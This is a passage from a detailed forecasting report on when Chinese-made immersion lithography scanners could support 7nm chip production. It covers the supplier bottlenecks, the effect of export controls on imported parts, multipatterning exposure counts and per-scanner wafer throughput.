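The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because both depend on ASML's history and three of the four calculations end with the same event, TSMC's 7nm production in 2018. That date partly reflects when TSMC wanted 7nm chips, since a capable scanner had already been on sale for three years. ASML's customers had to develop a 7nm process as they went along, while SMIC already runs one on ASML machines. SMIC could use a Chinese scanner for one layer at a time and compare the results with those from ASML's machines, a shortcut TSMC never had.

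The product method's result also depends on the choice of 2007. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that analysts at the bank UBS put China's lithography at about the level ASML had reached in 2004. Using 2004 instead, and counting China's progress from 2026, when UBS made the comparison, moves the result to between 2037 and 2040 (own arithmetic).

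The July reports barely change the forecast, because they concern an earlier milestone. AI Futures Project had already accounted for Yuliangsheng's plan for mass production "as early as 2027", and expected a machine similar to the NXT:1950i, which ASML first shipped in 2009. ASML's NXT:1980Di came six years after that, and TSMC's 7nm production nine years after it. Counting the same intervals from 2027 gives 2033 and 2036 again. If Aishengna's 2026 machines are already as good as the NXT:1950i, both dates become one year earlier, 2032 and 2035 (own arithmetic). Even those dates are optimistic, because ASML was shipping a production tool in 2009 and Aishengna's machines still need validation.

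### The case for a faster schedule

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully indigenous DUV tools by 2030. UBS expects China to produce immersion scanners in high volume within two to five years of September 2026 (late 2028 to late 2031). Its evidence includes a surge in Chinese patents, particularly for light sources and lasers.

These dates conflict less with the AI Futures Project forecast than they seem to. UBS estimated when China could build immersion scanners in volume, but those scanners could be 28nm machines. ASML took five years to get from its first immersion scanner in 2004 to the NXT:1950i, which fits the slow end of UBS's range (own arithmetic). Patel is stricter about where the parts come from but does not specify a process node or a number of machines. Someone could accept both predictions and still expect 7nm production on Chinese scanners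 to begin in the mid-2030s.

There are still good reasons to think China could beat ASML's pace. Its engineers know which designs worked, and they can take apart the ASML machines that Chinese fabs already own. Chinese companies have hired former ASML staff, and hackers have repeatedly broken into ASML's systems. Money is also less of a constraint. ASML's suppliers needed a commercial reason to spend, whereas the third phase of China's national chip fund has about $48 billion to invest, and lithography is one of its explicit targets. AI Futures Project says AI could also speed up the software and simulation work, although physical experiments would still take time.

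Whether fabs will use the machines is harder to predict. A fab loses output while toolmakers debug a new scanner on its wafers. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". Huawei now coordinates suppliers and fabs, and since the end of 2025 China has required fabs to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic makers. But a fab can meet that quota with etching and deposition tools and keep buying its scanners from ASML. CXMT and YMTC reportedly hold enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, so they can wait before adopting domestic scanners.

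Stricter export controls would weaken that option. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told the Financial Times that the controls could also speed up Chinese toolmakers' progress, but he still expects Chinese scanners to take several years to approach ASML's productivity.

In 2026, a group of Chinese academics and executives, including leaders of YMTC and the toolmaker Naura, proposed targets for the five-year plan that runs to 2030. They called for secure 28nm production on Chinese tools, stable production at 14nm, and trial operation of a fully domestic 7nm line. These targets are more modest than the fastest forecasts, since meeting them would give China only a trial domestic 7nm line in 2030.

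AI Futures Project's milestone is commercial production, which requires competitive yields. If the Chinese government wanted AI chips badly enough, it could accept poor yields and a high cost per chip, and use a trial line to start 7nm production on Chinese scanners a few years earlier.

### The EUV prototype

China is also trying to build an EUV scanner. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a state-run project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The machine generates EUV light but has not produced a working chip. Former ASML engineers helped build it, using parts from older ASML machines and from second-hand markets. The government wants it to produce chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources consider 2030 more realistic.

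Even if China makes chips with EUV in 2030, high-volume production would still be a long way off. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes to customers between 2006 and 2008, and TSMC began using the technology in mass production about a decade later. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, while ASML's production machines deliver roughly 600. AI Futures Project estimates that commercial 5nm production on Chinese EUV scanners will arrive between 2038 and 2044 using its industry-level method, or between 2037 and 2039 using its product-level method. UBS also thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV tools within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) that a one-off demonstration is possible but high-volume manufacturing within ten years is unlikely.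 Patel's prediction of "pre-commercial" EUV tools by 2030 is compatible with these forecasts, since ASML's own machines were pre-commercial for more than a decade. The scanner counts below therefore include no Chinese EUV scanners.

### Three paths to 2032

Nobody has published a year-by-year count of working Chinese immersion scanners, so the low, middle and high paths below rest on the following assumptions. A scanner counts as "working" if it routinely makes chips at 28nm or below.

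| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in 2026 | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| Built in 2027 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Built from 2028 | 10 a year | 20 in 2028, then 10 more each year | 40 in 2028, then 20 more each year |
| Time from construction to routine production | 3 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| Share that reach routine production | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| First scanners fit for 7nm | None working by 2032 | Built in 2030 | Built in 2029 |

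The middle path assumes Aishengna builds 10 machines in 2027, half its target, because supplier delays have already held back production in 2026. The two-year wait is consistent with SMIC's schedule, which allowed at least 15 months between the first reported tests and use in a production line. On this path, 7nm production begins in 2032, about midway between Patel's date of 2030 and AI Futures Project's mid-2030s dates. The high path uses the Financial Times figure for 2026 and the full target for 2027. On that path, China builds 100 scanners in 2031, about three-quarters of ASML's current annual output. The low path assumes fabs are as reluctant to adopt Aishengna's machines as they were to adopt SMEE's.

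The table gives the number of working scanners at the end of each year, with those fit for 7nm in brackets (own arithmetic).

| Year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2027 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 2028 | 0 | 4 | 29 |
| 2029 | 3 | 12 | 65 |
| 2030 | 6 | 28 | 119 (54) |
| 2031 | 12 | 52 | 191 (126) |
| 2032 | 18 | 84 (32) | 281 (216) |

For scale, China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. The middle path reaches less than half that number by the end of 2032, while the high path passes it in 2031.

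For AI chips, the numbers in brackets matter most. A 28nm-class scanner could print the coarser layers of a 7nm chip, but the finest layers would still need an ASML machine, so the chips would count as made with foreign tools. The totals also include scanners used to make memory and other chips.

The high path is less likely than the low one because it requires production, validation and the move to 7nm all to go well. The total number of machines built by the end of 2027 should begin to show which path China is on, since it would be 10 on the low path, 15 on the middle and 32 on the high. Evidence of the scanners' speed and yield on production wafers at SMIC, Hua Hong or CXMT would be more informative, because a fab can take delivery of a scanner and never use it for production.

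## Which scanner parts limit the production rate?

Aishengna needs a working unit of every part to finish a scanner, so the scarcest part limits how many it can build in a year. Suppose its suppliers deliver 12 projection lenses, 40 lasers, 25 pairs of wafer stages and 50 water systems. Aishengna can then build only 12 scanners. Scanners already in fabs also need replacement parts. If fabs take 30 of the 40 lasers as replacements, only 10 remain for new scanners, and lasers become the limit instead of lenses.

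ASML has about 5,100 suppliers. China has only one or two known candidate suppliers for each main subsystem, and most of them began in universities or state institutes. Many took part in the 02 Special Project, a state programme for chipmaking equipment that began its lithography work in 2008. According to EqualOcean's *Deep Dive*, the state required companies in the project to offer their newest technology exclusively to SMEE, which designed each new scanner around what those suppliers had achieved. A late part could therefore delay a scanner's design as well as its assembly.

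### Projection optics

The projection lens shrinks the pattern on the photomask to a quarter of its size and focuses it on the wafer. It is a tall column of many lenses, and in immersion scanners it also includes mirrors. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* lists the lens's numerical aperture as 1.35, the highest in the industry.

Light from one point on the mask takes many paths through the column, and all of it has to arrive in phase. Any mismatch is called wavefront aberration, and a 7nm-capable scanner has to keep it below about a nanometre, roughly one two-hundredth of the wavelength. Distortion, which shifts parts of the pattern sideways, has to be similarly small because it adds directly to overlay error.

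The main Chinese candidates are Beijing Guowang Optical, the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, and the institute's spin-off, often called Guoke Precision. The Changchun group has worked on immersion optics for years. The group's *Optical coatings for projection objective immersion lithography* (Bi, Zhang and Shi, 2018) reviewed the necessary coatings and was funded by a national project.

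Evidence of a finished lens is much weaker, and most of it comes from anonymous forum posts. In *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, tphuang, gelgoog and colleagues cite a 2023 award notice for a lens 1.4 metres long, with an aperture of 1.35 and less than a nanometre of aberration and distortion. tokenanalyst and ZeEa5KPul's part of the same thread contains conflicting claims. One post credits Guowang with a 1.35 lens and Guoke with lenses of 0.75 and 0.82, which suit only dry scanners. Another quotes a text that gives an aperture of 0.93 for both companies' lenses, which is also a dry-scanner figure. Even if the award notice is accurate, it describes only one lens and doesn't show how many more its maker could produce.

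The Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng's scanner uses Zeiss lenses also suggests that Chinese lenses are not ready. It is unclear how Yuliangsheng would have obtained the Zeiss lenses, since Zeiss has been ASML's only supplier of projection optics since 1983, according to James. Yuliangsheng may have bought them second-hand, as the EUV project did with some of its parts. If so, its lens supply depends on how many old scanners come up for sale.

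Optics are slow to scale because each lens element goes through a long sequence of steps:

- **Blank.** Glassmakers produce very pure fused silica, and crystal growers produce calcium fluoride, which they have to cool slowly to avoid internal stress. Stress makes the crystal bend light differently depending on its polarisation.
- **Polishing.** Technicians polish the surface, measure it, correct errors of a few nanometres and measure again. The measuring instrument has to be more accurate than the surface.
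- **Coating.** Thin films reduce reflections. In an invented column with 40 surfaces, a 1% loss at each surface would leave 67% of the light, while a 0.5% loss would leave 82% (own arithmetic).
- **Assembly.** Engineers align the elements and test the whole column. One bad element can send it back for rework.

According to Jiang (2022), *Key Technologies and Applications of Excimer Laser as Light Sources in Lithography*, calcium fluoride is almost the only usable material for windows and prisms in the scanner's laser, but impurities make the crystal absorb more light, and heat and moisture damage its surface. The projection lens handles the same wavelength, but at lower intensity.

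Zeiss has to finish about five lenses every two weeks to supply ASML's roughly 130 immersion scanners a year. Revenue at Zeiss's chip-optics division grew from €1.2 billion in 2016 to €4.1 billion in 2024, or about 17% a year (own arithmetic). This revenue includes sales of EUV mirrors and reflects price rises, so its growth probably overstates growth in the number of immersion lenses. ASML plans to expand its immersion capacity by 30% in 2027 and is investigating another 30% for 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*.

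A newcomer can grow faster in percentage terms, since going from 5 lenses to 20 is a fourfold increase. But the previous section's middle path requires 50 lenses in 2031, and its high path requires 100. No Chinese company is publicly known to have delivered even five immersion lenses fit for 7nm production.

### The argon fluoride laser

The scanner's light comes from an argon fluoride excimer laser. A high-voltage pulse through a mixture of argon, fluorine and neon joins argon and fluorine atoms into molecules that exist only in an excited state. The molecules give off 193nm light and fall apart.

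An immersion scanner's laser has two gas chambers. The first produces a weak beam, which prisms and a grating narrow to almost a single wavelength. The second amplifies it. Jiang, who works at the Beijing laser maker RSLaser, says the two chambers have to fire within 5 nanoseconds of their intended timing, and often within 2, while pulsing 6,000 times a second.

The beam needs a narrow band of wavelengths because the projection lens focuses each wavelength at a slightly different depth. Jiang's requirements for immersion lasers show that multipatterning allows less drift. A picometre (pm) is a thousandth of a nanometre.

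| Process node | Maximum width of the band | Maximum drift of its centre |
|---|---|---|
| 45–28nm | 0.25 pm | 0.030 pm |
| 14nm | 0.25 pm | 0.018 pm |
| 7nm | 0.25 pm | 0.012 pm |

The 7nm limit allows the wavelength to drift by about one part in 16 million (own arithmetic). Established suppliers have also made the spectral bandwidth steadier. The bandwidth of Cymer's XLR 800ix varies by less than 2 femtometres (0.002 pm) within each exposure field, according to *Cymer Ships ArF Light Source for Lithography*.

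A less powerful laser takes longer to expose each wafer. A typical immersion laser delivers at least 60 watts, or 10 millijoules per pulse at 6,000 pulses a second. Japan's Gigaphoton had such a laser by 2006, two years after its 45-watt model, which fired 4,000 pulses a second (Mizoguchi 2006).

RSLaser shipped China's first high-power excimer laser for lithography in 2018. James reports that the company also has a 193nm prototype that runs at 4,000 pulses a second, but RSLaser designed it for 90nm and 65nm-class scanners. Gigaphoton had a laser with the same pulse rate in 2004. Raising the rate to 6,000 is difficult because each discharge leaves behind hot gas, metal dust and shock waves. Fans have to clear the space between the electrodes before the next pulse, and the higher rate cuts the time available from 250 microseconds to 167 (own arithmetic).

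The Chinese Academy of Sciences may be further ahead in the laboratory. tokenanalyst and ZeEa5KPul discuss an Academy paper that reports 8 to 12 millijoules at 6,000 pulses a second, or 48 to 72 watts. That would be enough power for an immersion scanner, but a production laser also has to hold its wavelength steady through tens of billions of pulses. AIRCAS (2024) reports a different Academy laser that uses crystals instead of gas and produces 60 milliwatts, a thousandth of what an immersion scanner needs.

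Jiang acknowledged in 2022 that Chinese lasers were still well behind the best foreign ones, and blamed a late start, too little early investment and weak basic materials. But he thought the gap could close, because the established makers were running out of large improvements.

### Wafer stages and the water system

A wafer stage carries the wafer under the lens. ASML's scanners have two, so they can expose one wafer while measuring and aligning the next, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:1460K*. With only one stage, the lens and laser would be idle during each measurement.

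ASML's published speeds give a rough idea of how fast the wafer stage must accelerate. The NXT:2050i handles up to 295 wafers an hour, or one every 12 seconds. A wafer holds roughly 100 exposure fields, each up to 33 millimetres long. If changing wafers takes two seconds, a tenth of a second is left for each field. If the stage spends half that time scanning and half reversing for the next field, it moves at about 0.66 metres per second and accelerates at nearly three times the force of gravity (own arithmetic). A second stage has to move the photomask four times as fast, because the pattern on the mask is four times as large.

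The stage then has to settle almost instantly. The 2.5nm overlay of ASML's flagship machines includes errors from the lens, the mask and the wafer, so the stage can contribute only about a nanometre. Sensors track its position continuously, and motors correct it during the scan.

Beijing U-Precision, a spin-off from Tsinghua University, is the best-known Chinese developer of these twin stages. No reliable public figures exist for the stages' acceleration or accuracy in an immersion scanner, or for how many the company has delivered.

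A poor immersion system can force an otherwise good scanner to run slowly. In this system, a hood around the bottom of the lens feeds purified water into the gap above the moving wafer and sucks it out at the edges. The water has to stay at a constant temperature, because its temperature affects how it bends light. The faster the stage moves, the more easily the water breaks away from the hood, and TrendForce notes that a single bubble, stray drop or watermark can spoil the pattern.

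ASML developed its system with Zeiss and Philips Research, and by the end of 2004 TSMC had used early versions to make working 90nm chips. The Chinese candidate is Zhejiang Qier, which has roots in Zhejiang University. As with U-Precision, there is no public record of its specifications or deliveries.

Optics are the most likely long-run limit, followed by the laser. Both need rare materials and skills that few companies have, and public evidence suggests that Chinese suppliers either depend on foreign parts or lag far behind. Stages and water systems rely more on motors, sensors, pumps and control software, which Chinese industry already makes for other uses. But this reasoning is based on the types of parts involved, and data on U-Precision and Qier are lacking, so stages could still be the bottleneck in the next few years.

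### What if Japan and Germany stopped supplying parts?

According to The Information's sources, some critical parts in Aishengna's 2026 scanners were Japanese. A later Tom's Hardware article says "many", but "some" is probably closer to the original reporting, since TrendForce gives that version too. Both accounts blame local suppliers for the 2026 delays, which suggests that late Chinese parts, rather than a shortage of Japanese ones, were the immediate limit on production.

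Nobody has publicly identified the Japanese parts. James thinks Chinese substitutes are weakest in lasers and precision optics. A Gigaphoton laser could be one of the parts, because the company's main rival, Cymer, belongs to ASML. Nikon and Canon also have relevant optical expertise, and China's EUV prototype reportedly contains parts from both companies' DUV scanners.

Governments have paid more attention to such parts over time. In early 2023, SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* criticised the United States, Japan and the Netherlands for leaving scanner components out of their agreement on export controls. More recently, Tom's Hardware's *China injects tens of billions of dollars in chipmaking tools* reported that many Chinese-made tools contain Western components that governments already restrict or soon will.

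If imports of parts were cut off completely, Aishengna would have to stop building scanners once its stock ran out. The table applies such a cut-off to the middle path from January 2028, assuming that Chinese suppliers cannot replace the parts before 2031. One year's stock means parts for the 20 scanners planned for 2028, with none kept as spares (own arithmetic).

| Scenario | Scanners built by end of 2030 | Working at end of 2032 | Working and fit for 7nm |
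|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | 105 | 84 | 32 |
| Cut-off with one year's stock | 35 | 28 | 0 |
| Cut-off with no stock | 15 | 12 | 0 |

The last column falls to zero because, on the middle path, China does not produce scanners fit for 7nm until 2030. Even a large stockpile of today's parts might not help, since a 7nm scanner may need better ones. Scanners built with Chinese replacements in 2031 would take two years to reach routine production, so domestic tools would make no 7nm chips before 2033 in either cut-off scenario.

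Fully domestic output is already zero, so cutting off imported parts could only change when it starts. Chinese suppliers would gain a guaranteed customer, which might bring the date forward. But Aishengna would lose the imported parts that let it test the rest of the machine while local suppliers catch up. Losing them before fabs have validated the scanner would probably delay the start overall.

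Replacing the parts that Aishengna buys directly would not be enough either. The China Project's *China’s semiconductor industry can’t quit German optics* (2023) found that SMEE buys its optical systems from Chinese companies that use foreign suppliers themselves. The article compares this to Japan's satellites in the 1980s, which were "100% domestic" only if one ignored where the main contractors got their components. A scanner with a Chinese lens made from imported calcium fluoride would still count as a domestic tool.

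### How fast could Chinese suppliers expand?

Money is the smallest constraint on scanner production. Potkin (2026) identifies Aishengna's state-owned shareholders as Shanghai Electric Holding and a subsidiary of Shanghai International Trust. These shareholders and the national chip fund can pay for factories before the factories have customers. Lens makers could buy more crystal furnaces, polishing machines and measuring instruments at once. State money can also support two suppliers for the same part, so that one failure doesn't stop production. But each supplier then gets fewer orders to learn from, and fabs have to match scanners whose lenses have different small errors.

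Reverse engineering is most useful for parts whose performance depends on their design. An engineer who takes apart a water hood can measure its channels and copy them. Taking apart a lens reveals its shape and materials, but not how Zeiss polished it to that shape or kept the crystal free of stress. AI Futures Project cites a Reuters report that about 100 recent graduates are taking apart components for the EUV project and earn bonuses for reassembling them.

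*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) argues that a ban on servicing ASML's scanners in China would make reverse engineering much more effective. Its anonymous author, who describes 30 years of work in lithography, estimates that China has 350 ASML immersion scanners, worth over $25 billion. If ASML had to abandon them, Aishengna could take over their maintenance and study them part by part. It could also collect the performance data that ASML uses to improve its machines, which even the fabs cannot see today. Liu (2026), in *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*, similarly reports that China's lithography push does not endanger ASML's dominance unless the United States intervenes.

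This is a serious objection to a servicing ban, but it is strongest for software, sensors and stages. It is weaker for lenses, because engineers can learn from performance data that a lens is drifting out of focus without learning how to make a better one. Chinese engineers can already dismantle some of the machines they own, although fabs have little reason to sacrifice a working scanner. @lithos_graphein also rejects forecasts that China will build advanced immersion scanners by 2030, so even on this view the ban would speed up a slow programme.

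Experienced recruits can bring skills that engineers can't learn by taking machines apart. In a 2021 survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, seven industry experts rated skilled people about as important to China's toolmakers as investment, blueprints and access to equipment combined. The sample is tiny, but China's EUV project supports the finding: people involved said the prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML staff. To make lenses, Aishengna's suppliers would need people from Zeiss, Nikon or Canon.

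Suppliers also have to prove that new parts work in a fab, and AI Futures Project points out that less experienced fabs may struggle to tell whether the scanner or another step caused a defect. If a supplier increases production before it knows the cause, it may repeat the same fault in every unit.

Nikon's sales suggest that chipmakers may not adopt a new scanner even if it performs well. @lithos_graphein considers Nikon's immersion scanners as good as ASML's, yet Nikon sold only 11 in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next. This is less discouraging for China because Nikon's customers could choose ASML, an option Chinese fabs would lose under a complete ban.

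### Spare parts compete with new scanners

Service and upgrades brought in about 30% of ASML's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or €2.8 billion, though that includes EUV machines. Chinese fabs already use independent engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML scanners running, according to Tom's Hardware.

Demand for spares could become large after a cut-off because parts such as laser chambers wear out. Jiang lists maximum chamber lives of 60 billion pulses for an earlier Gigaphoton model and 120 billion for Cymer's XLR 800ix. A laser that fires 6,000 times a second for a quarter of the time produces about 47 billion pulses a year. At that rate, the Gigaphoton chamber would last up to about 15 months and the Cymer chamber up to about two and a half years.

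If China's 350 ASML scanners all have two-chamber lasers, they would need about 280 to 550 replacement chambers a year. Building 20 new scanners would take only 40 chambers (own arithmetic). Replacement demand could be lower, because some of the 350 may be in foreign-owned fabs that the MATCH Act would exempt, and workshops may be able to refurbish worn chambers. It could also be higher if Chinese replacements wear out sooner than foreign ones.

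RSLaser would therefore face far more demand for spares than for new lasers, assuming it could make chambers that fit ASML's machines. Using a chamber to keep an ASML scanner running would also yield more chips than putting it in a new Chinese scanner, because the ASML machine is faster and can already make 7nm chips. A government that wanted as many AI chips as possible would repair the existing ASML scanners first. This would prolong foreign-tool output but leave fewer lasers for the Chinese scanners on which domestic-tool and fully domestic output depend.

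## How many 7nm-class wafers could one scanner process?

One of ASML's mature immersion scanners can process roughly 2,900 7nm-class wafers a month. A first-generation Chinese scanner might process about 1,200, if it is accurate enough to print the densest layers. Either machine could process more than six times as many 28nm wafers, because a 28nm wafer needs about six immersion exposures and a 7nm wafer needs about 40.

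### What one exposure can print

Engineers describe dense patterns by their pitch, the distance from one line to the next, which covers one line and one gap. When a scanner prints repeated lines in a single exposure, the factor k₁ in the Rayleigh criterion cannot fall below 0.25. For immersion DUV, that gives:

thinnest line = 0.25 × 193nm ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36nm

smallest pitch = 2 × thinnest line ≈ 72nm

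Real scanners fall slightly short of this. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* gives a resolution of 38nm or 40nm, depending on how the machine lights the mask, so the smallest practical pitch is 76 to 80nm.

SMIC's N+3 process needs much finer lines. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a pitch of 32.5nm in the lowest wiring layer of a Huawei Kirin 9030 phone processor, measured by cutting the chip open. More than two of those lines must fit in the space where a single exposure could print one. The fifth wiring layer and those above it have pitches of 80nm or more, which a single exposure can print. SMIC therefore needs multipatterning mainly for the transistors, their contacts and the lowest four wiring layers.

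### Three ways to print finer lines

Litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE) splits a dense pattern between two photomasks. The scanner prints every other line, and an etching tool cuts those lines into a hard mask, a durable film that preserves the pattern. The fab then coats the wafer with fresh photoresist, and the scanner prints the remaining lines in the gaps. After a second etch, the hard mask holds the whole pattern, and a final etch copies it into the layer below. The version with a third round is called LELELE. LELE can print shapes that turn corners, but any misalignment between exposures makes the gaps uneven.

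Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids that weakness by creating the extra lines without a second exposure:

1. The scanner prints lines at twice the final pitch, and an etching tool cuts them into a temporary film. Engineers call these temporary lines mandrels.
2. A deposition tool coats the tops and sides of the mandrels with an even film.
3. An etching tool removes the film from the flat surfaces, leaving a thin wall, or spacer, on each side of every mandrel.
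4. Another etch removes the mandrels. Each one leaves two spacers behind, which doubles the number of lines.
5. A final etch copies the spacers into the layer below.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) does this twice. After step 4, an etching tool copies the spacers into a second temporary film, and the copies serve as mandrels for another round, so each printed line becomes four. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC makes N+3's fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form its transistors, by printing mandrels at a 128nm pitch and dividing that pitch by four to reach 32nm. According to chentfred's *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, SAQP with an immersion scanner could reach a pitch as low as 19nm.

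The table counts the steps in a simple version of each method, before any cuts (own count).

| Method | Exposures | Spacer depositions | Etching and removal steps | Finest pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LELE | 2 | 0 | 3 | About 38nm in principle |
| SADP | 1 | 1 | 4 | About 38nm |
| SAQP | 1 | 2 | 7 | About 19nm |

SADP and SAQP save less scanner time than they seem to, because they produce only long parallel lines. A circuit needs breaks in those lines, and the scanner has to print the breaks with separate cut masks. Breaks that are too close together for one exposure need different masks. According to chentfred, an SAQP layer can need up to four cut or block masks as well as the original mask, which makes five exposures. Restricting a design to straight lines can also make the chip bigger. Van den Brink (2014), in *The right moves to 10 nanometer and beyond*, put the increase at 15% of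 die area for a 10nm chip.

A hybrid method, self-aligned LELE, uses two exposures for the lines but puts a spacer around the first set, so a small misalignment of the second set can't narrow the gap between the two sets. It also needs fewer cuts because the lines can start and stop where the designer wants.

### How many exposures does a 7nm wafer need?

The most widely repeated count comes from van den Brink, ASML's former technology chief. He listed six lithography steps at 28nm, eight at 20nm, 23 at 10nm and 34 for a 7nm chip made without EUV. The 34 steps cover only seven layers, one of which takes nine exposures. With EUV, the same seven layers would take nine exposures in total.

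Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices* and Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* also give 34. The first cites ASML and the second probably relies on the same slides, so they add little independent support. Van den Brink was also making the case for EUV, which ASML was preparing to sell for high-volume production. In eeNews Europe's *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML*, he said that without EUV some 7nm layers would need as many as 13 immersion passes.

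The best count for SMIC itself is higher than 34. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) puts SMIC's 7nm process at more than 60 lithography layers, about 40 of them critical. Older or simpler scanners can print many of the other layers. James cites a comparison that found only about 19 masks in a DUV-only 7nm process, but it counted only the spacer-based masks up to the second metal layer. Forty immersion exposures per wafer is therefore a reasonable central figure for SMIC's N+2 process, with a range of 34 to 60.

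N+3 probably needs only slightly more exposures than N+2. A contributor to the industry forum SemiWiki estimated the exposures for the four densest wiring layers from images of the breaks in their lines. The table combines those estimates with measurements by Ahmad and Wagner, who gave N+2's pitches mostly as percentage differences from N+3's, so the N+2 figures are approximate.

| Wiring layer | N+2 pitch | N+2 exposures | N+3 pitch | N+3 exposures |
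|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 (lowest) | 40nm | 4 | 32.5nm | 4 or 5 |
| M1 | 42nm | 4 | 38nm | 4 |
| M2 | 42nm | 3 | 40nm | 3 |
| M3 | 44nm | 3 | 44nm | 3 |
| Total | | 14 | | 14 or 15 |

The counts leave out the vertical connections between layers, and the SemiWiki contributor thinks the lowest set of these may also need one more exposure on N+3. The contributor says M1 uses SAQP, while Ahmad and Wagner say it uses SADP, but the number of exposures is the same because both methods print the mandrels once. If N+2 needs 40 exposures in total, N+3 would need 40 to 42 (own arithmetic).

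In return, N+3 fits about 22% more transistors on a wafer, judging by the size of its basic circuit cells (own calculation from Ahmad and Wagner's measurements). If N+3's yields were as good, a fab short of scanners would therefore prefer it.

*SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), by the chip-teardown firm TechInsights, identified N+3 as a scaled-up version of SMIC's 7nm process, much less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm. 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* reports that TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy expected "significant yield challenges", mainly because SMIC prints such tightly packed wiring with DUV. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) went further and judged N+3 unsuitable for data-centre chips, whose large dies would yield poorly. That judgement concerns commercial viability, since poor yield reduces the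 number of good chips on each wafer but not the number of wafers the scanner can process.

According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing both processes to Hua Hong at the government's direction, so more than one company may soon make 7nm chips. They also describe a possible N+4 process with about 20% more transistors per square millimetre than N+3. It would probably need SAQP for M2, and perhaps for M1, which would add deposition and etching steps and possibly more cuts.

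### From exposures to wafers

One scanner's monthly output follows from four numbers:

wafers per month = exposures per hour × hours per month × availability ÷ immersion exposures per wafer

An average month has 730 hours. Availability is the share of that time when the machine is fit to run.

For a mature machine, the NXT:1980 series is the natural choice because SMIC can make 7nm chips with it. ASML (2015) rated the original NXT:1980Di at 275 wafers an hour, and ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* lists 330 for a newer version. Patel and colleagues thought 330 was optimistic because it assumes a low dose, meaning little light per exposure. They allowed for twice the dose and an older machine, and arrived at 165 exposures an hour. ASML gives the NXT:1980Di an uptime of more than 97%. The calculation is then:

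165 × 730 × 0.97 ÷ 40 ≈ 2,900 wafers per month

The Chinese scanner's speed is unknown, but ASML's NXT:1950i, the model it reportedly resembles, processed 175 wafers an hour according to Raaijmakers, in *ASML reduces DUV overlay error to 1 nanometer*. Halving that to allow for a realistic dose gives about 88. For availability, ASML's early EUV scanners are a useful precedent, since they were also a new kind of machine that customers were still learning to run. Semiconductor Engineering put their availability at roughly 70% to 80%. At 75%, the Chinese scanner's output would be:

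88 × 730 × 0.75 ÷ 40 ≈ 1,200 wafers per month

The table adds a slower Chinese scanner, with assumed values, and the same machines at 28nm (own arithmetic).

| Scanner | Exposures per hour | Availability | 28nm wafers per month (6 exposures) | N+2 wafers per month (40 exposures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML NXT:1980Di | 165 | 97% | 19,500 | 2,900 |
| Chinese, similar to NXT:1950i | 88 | 75% | 8,000 | 1,200 |
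| Chinese, slow and unreliable | 60 | 60% | 4,400 | 660 |

A fab that starts 30,000 N+2 wafers a month would need about 10 of the ASML scanners or 25 of the faster Chinese ones. N+3 takes 42 exposures, which lowers each scanner's output by about 5%. The uncertainty in the exposure count matters more. The ASML scanner could process 3,400 wafers a month at 34 exposures but only 1,900 at 60, and the faster Chinese scanner's output would fall from 1,400 to 800 over the same range.

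ASML's product description, reproduced by the trade catalogue eTesters, reports that its latest machines have processed more than 6,000 wafers in a day. At that pace a scanner could support about 4,600 N+2 wafers a month, but a record day is weak evidence of average monthly output at a 7nm dose. The figure of 2,900 could also be too high, because a working scanner sometimes waits for wafers, runs tests or repeats a faulty exposure.

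Patel and colleagues' 2023 estimate for SMIC's first 7nm fab provides a rough check. They expected its 15 immersion scanners to support 30,000 wafers a month. Their inputs give that number only if the scanners never stop (15 × 165 × 730 ÷ 60 ≈ 30,100), but they also assumed that all 60 layers need an advanced immersion scanner. With 40 exposures and 97% availability, the same 15 machines would support about 44,000 wafers a month, roughly in line with Chinese rumours at the time that put the fab's capacity at 50,000.

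The formula gives the rate at which wafers leave a full production line. It does not give cycle time, which is how long a blank wafer takes to become a finished one. There is no reliable public figure for cycle time at SMIC's or TSMC's 7nm fabs. SEMI, the industry association, uses an average of four months for a large modern fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month. TechInsights' *China’s SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* notes that making 7nm chips without EUV takes longer. Long cycles do not reduce steady output, but they slow learning. With a four-month cycle, engineers who change an early step can see the effect on finished wafers only three times a year.

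### When is a scanner too inaccurate?

The figure of 1,200 wafers assumes that the Chinese scanner can align 7nm patterns well enough, which nobody has shown. At 28nm, a fab has to check about seven alignments between patterns, according to van den Brink's slides. At 7nm without EUV, it has to check 59 to 65, because each exposure has to line up with several earlier ones.

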